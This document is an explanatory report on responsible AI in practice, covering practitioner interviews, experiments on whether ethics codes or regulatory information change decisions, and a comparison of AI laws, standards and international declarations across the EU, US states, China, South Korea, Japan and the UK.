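Responsibility for a problem is often unclear, especially when several companies contribute to a system. Suppose a vendor built the hiring tool on another firm's language model and sold it to the company. The company holds the applicants' records, the vendor knows how the scoring works, and the model's developer knows what data went into it. Finding the cause of a bias might require all three kinds of information. Cobbe and colleagues (2023) use the term "accountability horizon" for the point beyond which a company cannot see who made which decision. Most executives of large companies think the developers of foundation models should deal with the risks of generative AI, but those developers may never see the applicants' data.

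Responsibility can be just as unclear within one company. Hadley and colleagues propose algorithm review boards, modelled on the committees that review research on human subjects. Many large companies say they already have an ethics board, but Deng and colleagues report that formal review boards are fairly rare in practice and often lack clear authority or resources, so a company may have a board that cannot stop a product.

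People in different jobs also have trouble understanding one another. Engineers are often not trained to explain fairness test results to managers, designers or lawyers, while people trained in law, ethics or design struggle to turn a policy into instructions for engineers. Interview studies from Dhanorkar and colleagues (2021) to Schor and colleagues (2024) found that many product managers and compliance staff felt unprepared for this. In workshops, designers and product managers admitted they had underestimated how much work fairness testing takes. Two employees can therefore agree on a principle and its importance while one asks for something the other cannot build in the time available.

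### Company size, industry and country

Start-ups find responsible AI harder than large firms do. Crockett and colleagues (2021) found that people in small businesses understood the value of checking for bias and explaining a model's decisions, but were too busy keeping the business going to do it. Large technology companies often have a team for this work. A start-up that publishes the same principles as a large firm may take them just as seriously but do much less to apply them.

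Industries have different needs and legal constraints. Banks must follow fair-lending rules and face limits on collecting demographic data. Every healthcare study in the review describes developers who struggled to share data with doctors because of privacy rules, so rules meant to protect patients can make it harder to ask doctors whether a system is safe. Arbelaez Ossa and colleagues (2024) found that healthcare experts also worried that speed and profit would conflict with patient care.

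Practice is not always better in industries with more laws. Park and colleagues (2022) studied finance, healthcare, human resources and other industries with existing privacy and discrimination laws. Organisations there often listed fairness testing as a formal requirement but rarely assigned it to anyone with the right skills.

National culture seems to matter too, although the evidence is thin. German practitioners told Sloane and colleagues (2022) that the country's tradition of works councils, which give employees a say in running a company, had helped establish ethical procedures. Norwegians in a 2024 study by Akbar and colleagues stressed equal results and user involvement in design, which has a long history in Norway. Di (2023) found that technology workers in the United States worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while those in China were more hopeful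 that it would reduce income gaps between regions.

Deng and colleagues treat the Chinese workers' optimism as a sign of low awareness. This reading is questionable because closing the income gap between regions is also a fairness goal. The two groups may have been thinking about different inequalities, and so disagreed about meaning or priority. An American researcher who asks mainly about race and gender could mistake that disagreement for ignorance.

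### Regulation as an argument inside companies

Regulation can influence a company before anyone enforces it. Practitioners who want money for responsible AI often tell their managers that a law applies or soon will. This works best in companies with an established legal department, whose warnings executives are used to hearing. Hollanek and colleagues (2025) found that some practitioners were already working with policy experts, including people who had helped draft the EU AI Act, to make sure their tools would comply with it. In Germany, Habiba and colleagues (2025) interviewed practitioners whose employers had formal requirements for explaining a model's decisions. The practitioners attributed these requirements to factors including regulation, customers' demands and internal policy.

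Practitioners can use this argument without sharing the regulator's views. An engineer who thinks a rule is misguided may still welcome it if it finally secures a budget for testing. This may help explain why so many practitioners complain in surveys about the lack of legal frameworks.

Regulation risks producing what legal scholars call symbolic compliance, in which a company creates the committees and paperwork that a law seems to require but carries on as before. Lauren Edelman found that after the United States passed laws against employment discrimination, companies set up personnel procedures, and courts accepted these as evidence of good conduct even where little else had changed. Waldman later described a similar pattern in privacy law. Some AI practitioners already fear that their reviews are turning into box-ticking. Deng and colleagues recommend that regulators ask companies to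 justify their trade-offs and show what they did about the risks they found, instead of demanding more forms.

### How people who build AI agents reason

*From Values to Frameworks* (Roberts and Zarrin, 2025) reports half-hour interviews with 11 people who develop, market or sell AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. Each person discussed three invented scenarios, which became more serious in stages and had ten parts in all. In the first, a sales agent uses high-pressure but legal tactics. In the second, a scheduling agent gives more work to men, younger people and people without children, and employers use the results to decide on bonuses and promotions. In the third, a purchasing agent switches to suppliers with lower emissions, which raises costs without the customer knowing why.

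The scenarios brought 12 values into conflict, the same 12 that Jakesch and colleagues had used in their survey. Most participants rarely mentioned these values. They talked about the law, company policy and business practice instead, and Roberts and Zarrin sorted their answers into three kinds of reasoning:

- **Customer-centric** reasoning leaves the decision to the customer as long as it is legal. One software engineer compared an AI agent to a note-taking program: "If I use OneNote to map a robbery is it OneNote's fault?"
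- **Design-centric** reasoning looks for safeguards in the product, such as a way for the agent to detect that its strategy is going wrong, or a person who makes the final decision.
- **Ethics-centric** reasoning appeals to moral duties beyond the law. A product manager said, "It doesn't need to be illegal to be wrong."

Most people relied mainly on one kind of reasoning throughout. Engineers leaned towards design-centric reasoning, while product and project managers were split between the other two kinds. All could sincerely say that a scheduling agent should be fair, but the first kind of reasoning would let the employer decide how to use the agent's results, the second would require a human check, and the third could lead the maker to change the product even if customers liked it. The main disagreement is over duties, and a survey that asks people to rank values would probably miss it.

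Eleven interviews are too few to show how common each kind of reasoning is or whether it depends on a person's job. Sorting the reasoning into kinds also took considerable judgement, with no reported check by a second reader. One engineering manager appears as an example of design-centric reasoning in one part of the paper and as consistently customer-focused in another. The interview script included a statement that the sales tactics were legal, which may have encouraged participants to talk about the law. The more reliable result is that participants rarely used the vocabulary of principles when they had to decide what to do.

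### Whether reading a code changes decisions

Interviews cannot show whether a principle caused a decision, because nobody knows what the person would have done without it. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested this with an experiment in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* The Association for Computing Machinery's code covers computing in general, not just AI. They recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers in the United States with at least five years' experience.

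Participants imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. Half, chosen at random, read that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it and could open the full text. The others read only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then read 11 dilemmas on subjects such as collecting users' data, honesty to customers and whether to report a problem. For each one, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure.

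The code made no statistically significant difference in any of the 11 dilemmas, either for students or for professionals. The table gives the results for two dilemmas based on real scandals. In one, the developer can write software that cheats a test, as Volkswagen's engineers did with diesel emissions. In the other, the developer can download company data onto a personal drive, much as an engineer at the self-driving car company Waymo took code home.

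| Choice | Group | Saw the code | Did not see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write software to cheat a test | Professionals | 43% (21 of 49) | 38% (21 of 56) |
| Write software to cheat a test | Students | 17% (5 of 29) | 21% (7 of 34) |
| Download company data to a personal drive | Professionals | 10% (5 of 49) | 11% (6 of 56) |
| Download company data to a personal drive | Students | 0% (0 of 29) | 3% (1 of 34) |

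Overall, 40% of the professionals were willing to write the cheating software, although 100 of the 105 had said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

The experiment was too small to support the conclusion in *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) that the effectiveness of ethical codes is "almost zero". With about 50 professionals in each group, it could reliably detect only a difference of roughly 27 percentage points or more, and correcting for 11 comparisons makes it even less sensitive. In one dilemma about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of those who did not. A gap that size can easily arise by chance in one of 11 comparisons, but it could also be a real effect.

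The control group also read about strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what the code adds to a general reminder to behave well. It tested the effect of reading the code once, whereas a company might train people on a code for years and discipline those who break it. Several similar experiments in other fields found that people made fewer unethical choices when they had a code, while others found no effect. On this evidence, handing developers a code probably won't change their decisions very much.

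News stories may have more influence. Nineteen of the students recognised the Volkswagen scandal, and none of them said they would write the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But McNamara and colleagues did not randomly assign students to hear about the scandal. Students who follow the news may be more cautious anyway, or may have known which answer looked bad.

### Whether information about regulation changes managers' plans

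Cuéllar, Larsen and colleagues published a larger experiment, this one about law, in *Does Information About AI Regulation Change Manager Evaluation of Ethical Concerns* (2022). Most of the details are in the team's earlier working paper, *How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2019). In August 2019 the team surveyed 1,245 managers in healthcare, retail, and automotive and transport, all at American businesses with at least 50 employees.

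All the managers read a paragraph about the growing use of AI. One group then read that businesses should think about transparency, bias, safety and privacy. The other four groups each read about a different kind of regulation. The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year, from none to ten or more, and rated the importance of five ethical issues. The table compares each of the four groups with the group that read nothing about regulation.

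| What the managers read about | Planned uses of AI | Ethical issues they rated as more important |
|---|---|---|
| A proposed general law, the Algorithmic Accountability Act | About 16% fewer | Safety |
| The approach of their own industry's regulator | No significant change | Safety, bias, transparency |
| Existing law on negligence, employment and civil rights | Significantly fewer | Safety, privacy |
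| California's consumer privacy law | Fewer, but clearly so only after adjusting for differences between managers and firms | Safety, privacy |

The managers planned to use AI in 3.4 processes on average, and reading about the general law reduced that number by 0.55. A reminder of existing law had at least as large an effect, although it didn't change their legal position. Many managers had apparently not been thinking about the liability they already faced.

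Lee and colleagues suggest that rules from a familiar regulator deter managers less than a broad law does. Another possible explanation is the wording of the texts shown to managers. Those in the automotive group read that their regulator wanted to remove unnecessary barriers and preferred voluntary guidance. That probably didn't discourage them from using AI, and their answers are included in the result for industry regulators.

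None of the four texts made managers more concerned about layoffs. This is consistent with companies' guidelines and surveys, which seldom treat jobs as part of responsible AI. *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the team's summary for Brookings, suggests that managers respond most readily to concrete problems. An accident is easier to recognise and measure than a biased or unexplained decision.

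The experiment recorded what managers said within a few minutes of reading a paragraph, not what they later did. Some may have rated ethics more highly because they took a text about regulation as a hint that they should. Using AI in fewer processes is also not necessarily bad. Managers might drop uses they could not defend in court, as the regulation intends, but they might also drop useful ones because they are unsure of the law. The survey had no question about which uses they would drop.

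The two experiments are consistent with the interviews, in which practitioners say that legal risk persuades their managers more readily than an appeal to ethics. The experiments do not quite show that law works where principles fail, because one measured choices in a dilemma, the other measured ratings and plans, and both took place before the release of ChatGPT.

Managers who read about the general law also planned to spend three percentage points more of their AI budget on strategy, mostly by taking money from training employees to use AI and from buying AI products. Strategy took about 15% of the budget on average. Larsen and Lee (2022), in *AI Ethics, Regulation & Firm Implications*, describe this change as regulation forcing firms to "think". They recommend that companies strengthen their internal audits and bring in outside examiners before the law requires it. That would be harder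 for smaller companies. Firms with revenue below $10 million cut their plans for AI more sharply than larger ones, while managers at large firms who read about existing law became more concerned about ethics and planned to hire more managers.

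## What the law requires in different jurisdictions

Governments have put transparency, fairness and human oversight into law, but the duties vary widely. The EU will require the developer of a hiring tool to test and document it before selling it, while Colorado will require the employer to explain a rejection. Japan's AI law has no fines. Several of these laws changed in 2026, and some of the heaviest duties have not yet taken effect. None of the laws settles whether a fair tool needs equal precision or equal selection rates across groups.

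### The EU AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, is the most detailed of these laws. It is risk-based, meaning that the rules get stricter as the possible harm increases. The Act bans a few practices, such as using software to infer employees' emotions at work, except for medical or safety reasons. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and those in regulated products, such as medical devices. Separate rules have applied to general-purpose models since August 2025.

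The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, came into force. It postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, the postponement was needed because the technical standards that explain how to comply were late and national authorities were not set up on time.

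Other parts of the Act already apply, and the National Law Review warns companies against treating the Omnibus as a broad pause. According to DLA Piper's *Deployer obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission began enforcing a set of transparency rules on 2 August 2026, including rules on labelling deepfakes. The Omnibus also added a ban, effective 2 December 2026, on AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent.

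The postponement can exempt a hiring tool from the high-risk duties beyond the new date of 2 December 2027. If the maker puts the tool on the EU market before then, the duties will apply only if it significantly changes the design after that date. New customers can keep buying the old version, because the exemption depends on when the first copy went on sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those for private employers have no such deadline. This gives the maker a reason to launch early and then change little. Most software companies update their products often, so how long the exemption lasts will depend on what authorities count as a significant change.

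The Omnibus also affects the dispute between the engineer and the lawyer over asking applicants for their ethnicity. EU data protection law restricts the use of such sensitive data. The AI Act already let makers of high-risk systems use it to find and correct bias, and the Omnibus has extended that permission to employers who use the systems, and to other kinds of AI. The company must show that synthetic or anonymised data would not be enough. It must also keep the data secure, not share it, and delete it after correcting the bias. The engineer may therefore ask, under conditions that the lawyer would probably have wanted anyway. The extension does not oblige the company to look for bias.

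### Federal policy and state laws in the United States

The United States has no general federal AI law, and the federal government has tried to stop states from regulating AI themselves. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a spending bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. The order called for "a minimally burdensome national policy framework", according to Stanford HAI. It directed the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. It could not repeal those laws, because only an act of Congress or a valid federal rule can preempt (override) state law.

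The order singled out Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination", which it said might force AI models to produce false results to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The federal government and Colorado both claimed to be defending fair treatment, but the order's position is close to the engineer's in the argument about the hiring tool, while Colorado's ban was closer to the regulator's.

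Colorado has since dropped most of that law. The 2024 version, which never took effect, would have required companies to take steps to prevent discrimination by AI. A federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026), and the governor signed a replacement on 14 May. The replacement removed several duties, including a requirement that developers report known discrimination risks to the state's attorney general within 90 days, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

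The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers technology that "materially influences" decisions about jobs, loans, housing, education and similar matters. It relies mainly on notices, explanations and a right to human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

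Only the attorney general can enforce these new duties. Until 2030, the office must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before taking action if the office considers a fix possible, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. Such a small budget suggests that legislators expected few cases, even though the law applies to most employers, landlords and lenders in the state who use such tools.

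Businesses and consumer groups both objected to the attorney general's draft rules for the new law. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least a year between the final rules and the first duties (Crenshaw, 2026, *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*). The attorney general had offered to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but the Chamber replied that such a statement would not bind anyone. The privacy group EPIC and two other organisations asked for stronger rules.

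California also has rules on automated decisions that start on 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that these rules apply only when technology substantially replaces a human decision. Colorado's law also applies when technology guides or assists one. If the hiring tool rejected low scorers automatically, California's rules would cover those rejections. They would not apply if a recruiter read each application, understood the score and had the authority to overrule it. Colorado's law would still apply in that case if the score affected the result, and it requires the company to offer human oversight.

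States also define discrimination by AI differently. An Illinois law, in effect since January 2026 according to AI Law Tracker, forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect on protected groups. The Texas law that took effect the same month prohibits only intentional discrimination, and unequal results alone do not prove intent. Using a tool that selects women at 0.4 times the rate of men could violate the Illinois law but not the Texas one. Federal employment law applies in both states, but in April 2025 the president told federal agencies to give low priority to cases based only on unequal results.

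Two other state laws deal with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10^26 operations must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, instead of the 15 days California usually allows.

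### China

China has separate rules for different kinds of data and online services instead of one general AI law. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and take steps to prevent discrimination when they choose training data and design their models. Services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms with the authorities. This lets the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, examine a chatbot before the public can use it.

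China finalised its labelling rules in March 2025, and they took effect that September. Providers must put a visible or audible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people, and a hidden one in the file's data. Platforms must check for the hidden label when users upload content. This form of transparency helps viewers and authorities recognise synthetic material, but it does not explain decisions made using AI, such as why a job applicant was rejected.

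China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 requires automated decisions about people to be transparent and their results to be fair. When such a decision has a major effect on someone, that person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made by automation alone. The EU's data protection law is similar in this respect, although China and the EU differ greatly on what the state may do with personal data.

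### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it lists sensitive uses, which it calls "high-impact", including hiring. Providers of high-impact AI must manage its risks, arrange human supervision, keep records and tell users that the product relies on AI. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large company could treat such a fine as a minor expense, so the law depends more on companies' willingness to obey an official order or protect their reputation.

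Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI research and use. Under the law, companies are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government can investigate harmful cases, give advice and publish what it learns. The law adds no fines, though older laws on privacy, copyright and employment still apply.

In 2023, the United Kingdom gave its existing regulators five principles instead of passing a general AI law. The principles are safety, transparency, fairness, accountability and the ability to challenge a decision. They have no legal force of their own, but the Equality Act already forbids discrimination in hiring, and data protection law covers automated decisions. Britain's data protection law came from the EU, but the two have started to diverge. EU law allows fully automated decisions with serious effects on people only in limited circumstances. A 2025 British law allows them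 more widely, as long as people can find out about the decision, contest it and ask for a human to step in.

### Three principles compared

The table shows how each regime treats transparency, fairness and human oversight. Penalties are the maximum for the main duties listed.

| Regime and systems | Transparency | Fairness | Human oversight | Who checks, and the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems, including hiring (from December 2027) | Maker gives employers instructions and accuracy figures; employer informs applicants and explains decisions on request | Maker examines data for bias and takes steps to correct it | Maker builds in ways to override the tool; employer appoints trained staff | Maker, then national authorities; €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
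| US federal law: hiring by any method | No general AI duty | Employer must not discriminate | No general AI duty | Employment agency and courts; damages and lost pay |
| Colorado: tools that influence important decisions (from January 2027) | Maker documents the tool; employer gives notice and explains rejections | Existing discrimination law | Employer offers review where "commercially reasonable" | Attorney general; $20,000 per violation |
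| California: tools that replace human decisions (from January 2027) | Business gives notice before use and information on request | Existing discrimination law | Business offers an opt-out or an appeal, with exceptions for some hiring tools | Privacy agency and attorney general; about $8,000 per intentional violation |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act: frontier models | Developer publishes safety plans and reports incidents | None | None | State authorities; $1 million per violation in California, up to $3 million for repeat violations in New York |
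| China: automated decisions and public generative AI | Company explains major decisions on request; services label generated content | Results must be fair; generative AI providers must prevent discrimination | People can refuse major decisions made by automation alone | Cyberspace Administration and other agencies; 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover under privacy law |
| South Korea: high-impact and generative AI | Provider informs users and labels generated content | No separate test | Provider of high-impact AI arranges supervision | Science ministry; 30 million won |
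| Japan: AI in general | Government guidance | Government guidance, plus existing law | Government guidance | Ministries can investigate and advise; no fine under the AI law |
| United Kingdom: automated decisions, under existing law | Company tells people about significant automated decisions | Employer must not discriminate | People can ask for a human to step in | Data protection regulator and tribunals; £17.5 million or 4% of turnover under privacy law |

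Transparency is the most common duty, but the laws differ on whom companies must inform. The EU makes the tool's maker inform the employer, Colorado makes the employer inform the applicant, and SB 53 makes the developer inform the public. Fairness is popular in published guidelines but has produced much less new law. Most of these governments rely on discrimination laws that predate modern AI and usually apply after someone has suffered harm.

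### What the hiring tool's maker owes

Suppose a vendor builds the hiring tool on another firm's language model and sells it to employers in Germany, Colorado and China. The vendor's duties differ a good deal from the employers' duties.

The vendor has the most legal duties in the EU. The Act applies even if the vendor has no office there, because it covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market. If the vendor launches the tool after 2 December 2027, it will have to assess the risks, examine its training data for bias, write technical documentation and enable the tool to keep logs. It must also give employers clear instructions that state the tool's accuracy and the measures used to calculate it. Under the European Commission's *Article 13*, the instructions must also describe how the tool performs for particular groups, but only "when appropriate". That clause does not require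 all four measures of fairness in the earlier example, so the vendor could leave out the unequal selection rates unless a standard or regulator requires more.

The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the vendor of a hiring tool to design it so that staff can understand its limits, ignore its output and stop it. Staff must also be able to guard against automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The Commission's *Article 26* requires the employer to tell applicants that it is using the tool and to appoint competent people to oversee it. Neither article requires a recruiter to read every application, but data protection law already restricts fully automatic rejections.

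The vendor of a hiring tool will do most of the checking itself. It will declare that the tool complies with the Act, attach the CE mark and register the tool in an EU database. National authorities can inspect the tool later and punish a false declaration. Among the listed sensitive uses, the Act currently requires outside assessors only for some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, so hiring tools don't need the independent audit that many people expect from EU regulation.

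The vendor may not know what data went into the language model. The AI Act requires the vendor to have a written agreement with the model's developer on the information and technical access the vendor needs to comply, and the Omnibus introduced fines for breaching this duty. The EU therefore partly accepts the view, common among executives, that model developers should deal with the risks, but it leaves the vendor responsible for the finished tool.

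In Colorado, the vendor must describe the tool's intended uses, its known limits, the kinds of training data behind it and how to review its output. The vendor must also tell employers about important updates and keep records for three years. It has no new duty to test for bias. But it can share liability if an employer uses the tool as intended and the tool leads to illegal discrimination. A contract cannot shift the cost of the vendor's own discrimination onto the employer.

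Colorado gives most of the other duties to the employer, which must tell applicants that it uses the tool and, within 30 days of a rejection, explain in plain language what part the tool played. A rejected applicant can correct wrong personal data, but not the score. The applicant can also ask for a review by a trained person who looks at the original evidence, has authority to change the decision and does not simply accept the tool's output. The employer must provide this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". An employer with 50,000 applicants might argue that it cannot afford many reviews, and nobody yet knows how far the attorney general or a court would accept that.

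China's rules on generative AI cover services for the public, so they probably would not apply to the vendor if it sold the tool only to employers. Under the privacy law, the employer has most of the duties because it decides why and how to use applicants' data. It must assess the effects on applicants before using the tool and explain major decisions on request. The vendor must follow the employer's instructions, protect the data and help the employer comply. If the vendor instead ran a public recruitment website that ranked candidates, it would owe these duties directly and might have to register its algorithm.

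Following the strictest rules everywhere would therefore save the vendor only some of the work. Its EU documentation would cover most of what Colorado requires, but rejected applicants would still need an answer within 30 days, and the documentation would not satisfy a Chinese regulator.

### How voluntary standards acquire legal force

Laws like these leave a lot of detail to technical standards. The US standards agency NIST published one of the best-known voluntary frameworks, the AI Risk Management Framework, in 2023. It divides risk management into four parts. "Govern" means deciding who is responsible, "map" means identifying how the system will be used and whom it could harm, "measure" means testing it, and "manage" means acting on the results. For the hiring tool, a company might map the risk to female applicants, measure selection and error rates, and then decide whether to retrain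 the tool or withdraw it. NIST sets no pass mark, so the engineer and the regulator could both follow the framework and still reach opposite conclusions about the tool.

The government can also revise NIST's framework for political reasons. The framework lists fairness "with harmful bias managed" as a feature of trustworthy AI. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from it.

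Two international standards bodies published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI, in December 2023. A company that adopts it must have an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct problems. Companies that want a certificate can get one from an outside auditor, which is not an option under NIST's framework. The certificate shows that the company has a working management system, not that a particular hiring tool is fair. European standards bodies are writing separate standards for the AI Act, partly because the Act addresses a product's risks to people's health, safety and rights.

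A voluntary standard can acquire legal force in several ways:

- **Presumption of compliance.** If a company follows a European standard that the Commission has formally listed for the AI Act, authorities presume that it meets the matching legal requirement. The company may use another method, but then it has to prove that its method works.
- **A legal defence.** Texas offers a defence to some companies that follow NIST's framework. Colorado's 2024 law did something similar for NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, but its replacement does not.
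- **Direct compulsion.** China's labelling rules came with a mandatory national standard that specifies the labels in detail.
- **Contracts and lawsuits.** A customer can require certification before it buys a tool. A court can also treat a well-known standard as evidence of what a careful company would have done.

The EU's approach gives standards bodies a lot of influence over what the principles mean. The Act requires the vendor to look for bias, but a standard is likely to explain how to measure it. Companies can more easily afford to send experts to the standards committees than trade unions or groups of job applicants can. The resulting rules could be more practical than legislators would have written, but they could also reflect companies' preferences. Codes of practice have less legal weight. According to the Omnibus, they do not give companies the presumption of compliance that a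 listed standard does.

The delay in the standards is partly a problem of substance, because writing them requires Europe to agree on what the principles mean as well as what they are called. Reaching that agreement has taken longer than passing the law did.

### Why regulators differ

Legal requirements differ partly because lawmakers adapt the laws they already have. The EU has long required manufacturers to check machinery and toys before sale, and the AI Act applies that method to software. Colorado treats a breach of its AI law as a deceptive trade practice, the category it uses for misleading advertising. China extended its supervision of online content to chatbots. The United Kingdom left AI to regulators who already dealt with privacy, competition and discrimination.

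These habits affect who receives protection and when. Product safety law applies before a sale, so it suits risks that an engineer can test for. Consumer law applies when a company treats someone unfairly, so it focuses on notices and complaints. A rejected applicant in Colorado may learn more about the decision than one in a country that checks only the product, but the tool used in Colorado may be less likely to have been well tested.

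Governments also want AI industries of their own. Japan's law mainly promotes AI research and use, while South Korea's both supports the industry and imposes duties on it. US federal policy treats state regulation as a threat to the country's lead in AI. The EU has moved in the same direction with the Omnibus, which reduces paperwork and penalties for smaller companies. The Omnibus also weakens the duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that staff had sufficient knowledge of AI, but now they only have to take measures to support it.

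Governments mean different things by security. China examines services before release if they could organise people or spread forbidden political content. California and New York are concerned with models that could escape their developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon. The EU AI Act excludes military and national security systems. A government that prioritises "safety" can therefore mean something that another government would call censorship or would leave out of AI law.

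Laws also differ in which systems they cover. The EU definition of AI, reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 14 Human oversight*, covers a machine-based system that "infers" how to produce its outputs. The Act's preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written by people. Colorado's law covers technology that processes personal data and computes a score, ranking or recommendation for a decision about someone, whether or not the technology is called AI.

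Suppose an employer replaces the hiring tool with a program that gives three points for a degree and one for each year of experience, then rejects everyone below ten. The program is probably not AI under the EU definition, because a person wrote all the rules. Colorado's law would still cover it, because the score decides who gets an interview. A self-driving car clearly uses AI under the EU definition, but it makes none of the decisions about jobs, loans or housing that Colorado regulates.

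### Whether EU rules spread abroad

The legal scholar Anu Bradford uses the term "Brussels effect" for the way EU rules spread to other countries. Companies may follow an EU rule everywhere because making one product is cheaper than making several, and governments may copy the rule. Bradford argues that the effect is strongest when the EU market is too large to abandon, the EU rule is the strictest, and a company cannot easily make a separate version for Europe.

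Data protection is the best precedent for EU rules spreading to other countries. China's privacy law resembles the EU's on automated decisions, and many other countries have borrowed from the EU's law too. The AI Act also seemed to be spreading at first. South Korea adopted a list of sensitive uses, and Colorado's 2024 law used terms such as "high-risk" and "deployer" (an organisation that uses an AI system). It helps that the Act covers foreign companies that sell in the EU, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows.

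The evidence since then is weaker. Colorado repealed its AI Act, the law that most resembled the EU's, before it took effect. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) connects the repeal with wider concern about over-regulation, citing the Trump administration's efforts against state laws and the EU's agreement to delay its own Act. The EU reached that agreement in the same month that Colorado's governor signed the replacement, so it can hardly have started the process in Colorado, but both governments were pulling back on AI regulation at about the same time.

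US opposition goes beyond domestic law. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules, he argued, discriminated against American companies. The threat may have made European governments more cautious, but it does not fully explain the delay, because the standards were late and large European companies had also asked for a pause.

The postponement most weakens the version of the Brussels effect in which companies apply EU rules worldwide. A vendor has little reason to rebuild its hiring tool globally for duties that start in December 2027, especially if an early launch exempts the current version. A hiring tool is also fairly easy to adapt for each country. The vendor could show European employers more test results, keep logs only for them and switch off automatic rejections in Germany.

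General-purpose models are harder to split by market, because training a separate model for Europe would be very expensive. The EU's duties for these models are already in force, so if its AI rules change what companies do elsewhere, the change will probably appear first in general-purpose models, although it would do little for a job applicant in Texas.

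## Which governments and companies sign joint declarations

Almost every government with a large AI industry has endorsed several international declarations on responsible AI, and most leading AI companies have made joint promises of their own. How vague a text is only partly explains how many signatures it attracts. Governments readily endorse detailed duties for companies, and companies accept demanding promises as long as they can judge for themselves whether they have kept them. Support weakens when an outsider checks compliance, and some refusals have more to do with politics than with the text.

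### What governments have endorsed

The table lists the main international declarations, none of which is binding, with the most specific duty in each.

| Declaration | Governments behind it | Most specific duty |
|---|---|---|
| OECD principles (2019, revised 2024) | 42 in 2019; 47 by the revision, counting the EU | Make it possible to override, repair or shut down a harmful system, "as appropriate" |
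| UNESCO recommendation (2021) | All 193 member states | Do not use AI for mass surveillance or social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) |
| G7 Hiroshima code (2023) | Seven countries and the EU, plus a wider group of supporters | Developers test advanced models and publish their capabilities and limits |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | 28 countries and the EU | Developers of frontier models test them for safety |
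| Paris declaration (2025) | About 60, counting the EU and the African Union | Set up a network to study AI's effects on work |
| New Delhi Declaration (2026) | 86 countries and two organisations at first, 91 in all later | Cooperate voluntarily on seven subjects, including secure and trusted AI |
| Carolina Principles (2026) | All G20 members, according to the US | Limit new regulation to matters that existing law cannot handle |

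The numbers are not directly comparable, because governments endorsed these texts in different ways. UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted its recommendation at a general conference on behalf of all its members, which did not then include the United States. No government had to sign separately, and one that disliked the text would have had to object in public. By contrast, a country outside the OECD has to choose to adhere to the OECD's principles, so its adherence is somewhat better evidence of support.

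Some totals also overstate how many countries signed. ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counts the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency that finances farming projects, among the 88 "nations". The National (2026) more accurately reports 86 countries and two international organisations. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined after the summit.

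A joint declaration with few signatories can matter more than one with many if those few can regulate the companies developing advanced AI. *Shaping Global AI Governance*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, points out that most of these global companies are based in a G7 country. The seven G7 governments therefore have more influence over frontier models than dozens of governments without that regulatory power.

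The Hiroshima code, with 11 items for organisations that develop advanced AI, is the most detailed of these texts. Under the code, developers should use methods such as red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave, and monitor for misuse after release. They should also help users recognise AI-generated content, for instance with watermarks. CSIS reports that a "Friends Group" of 49 countries and regions supported the process by May 2024. The code leaves nearly all of the work to companies, so a government could join without changing its own practices.

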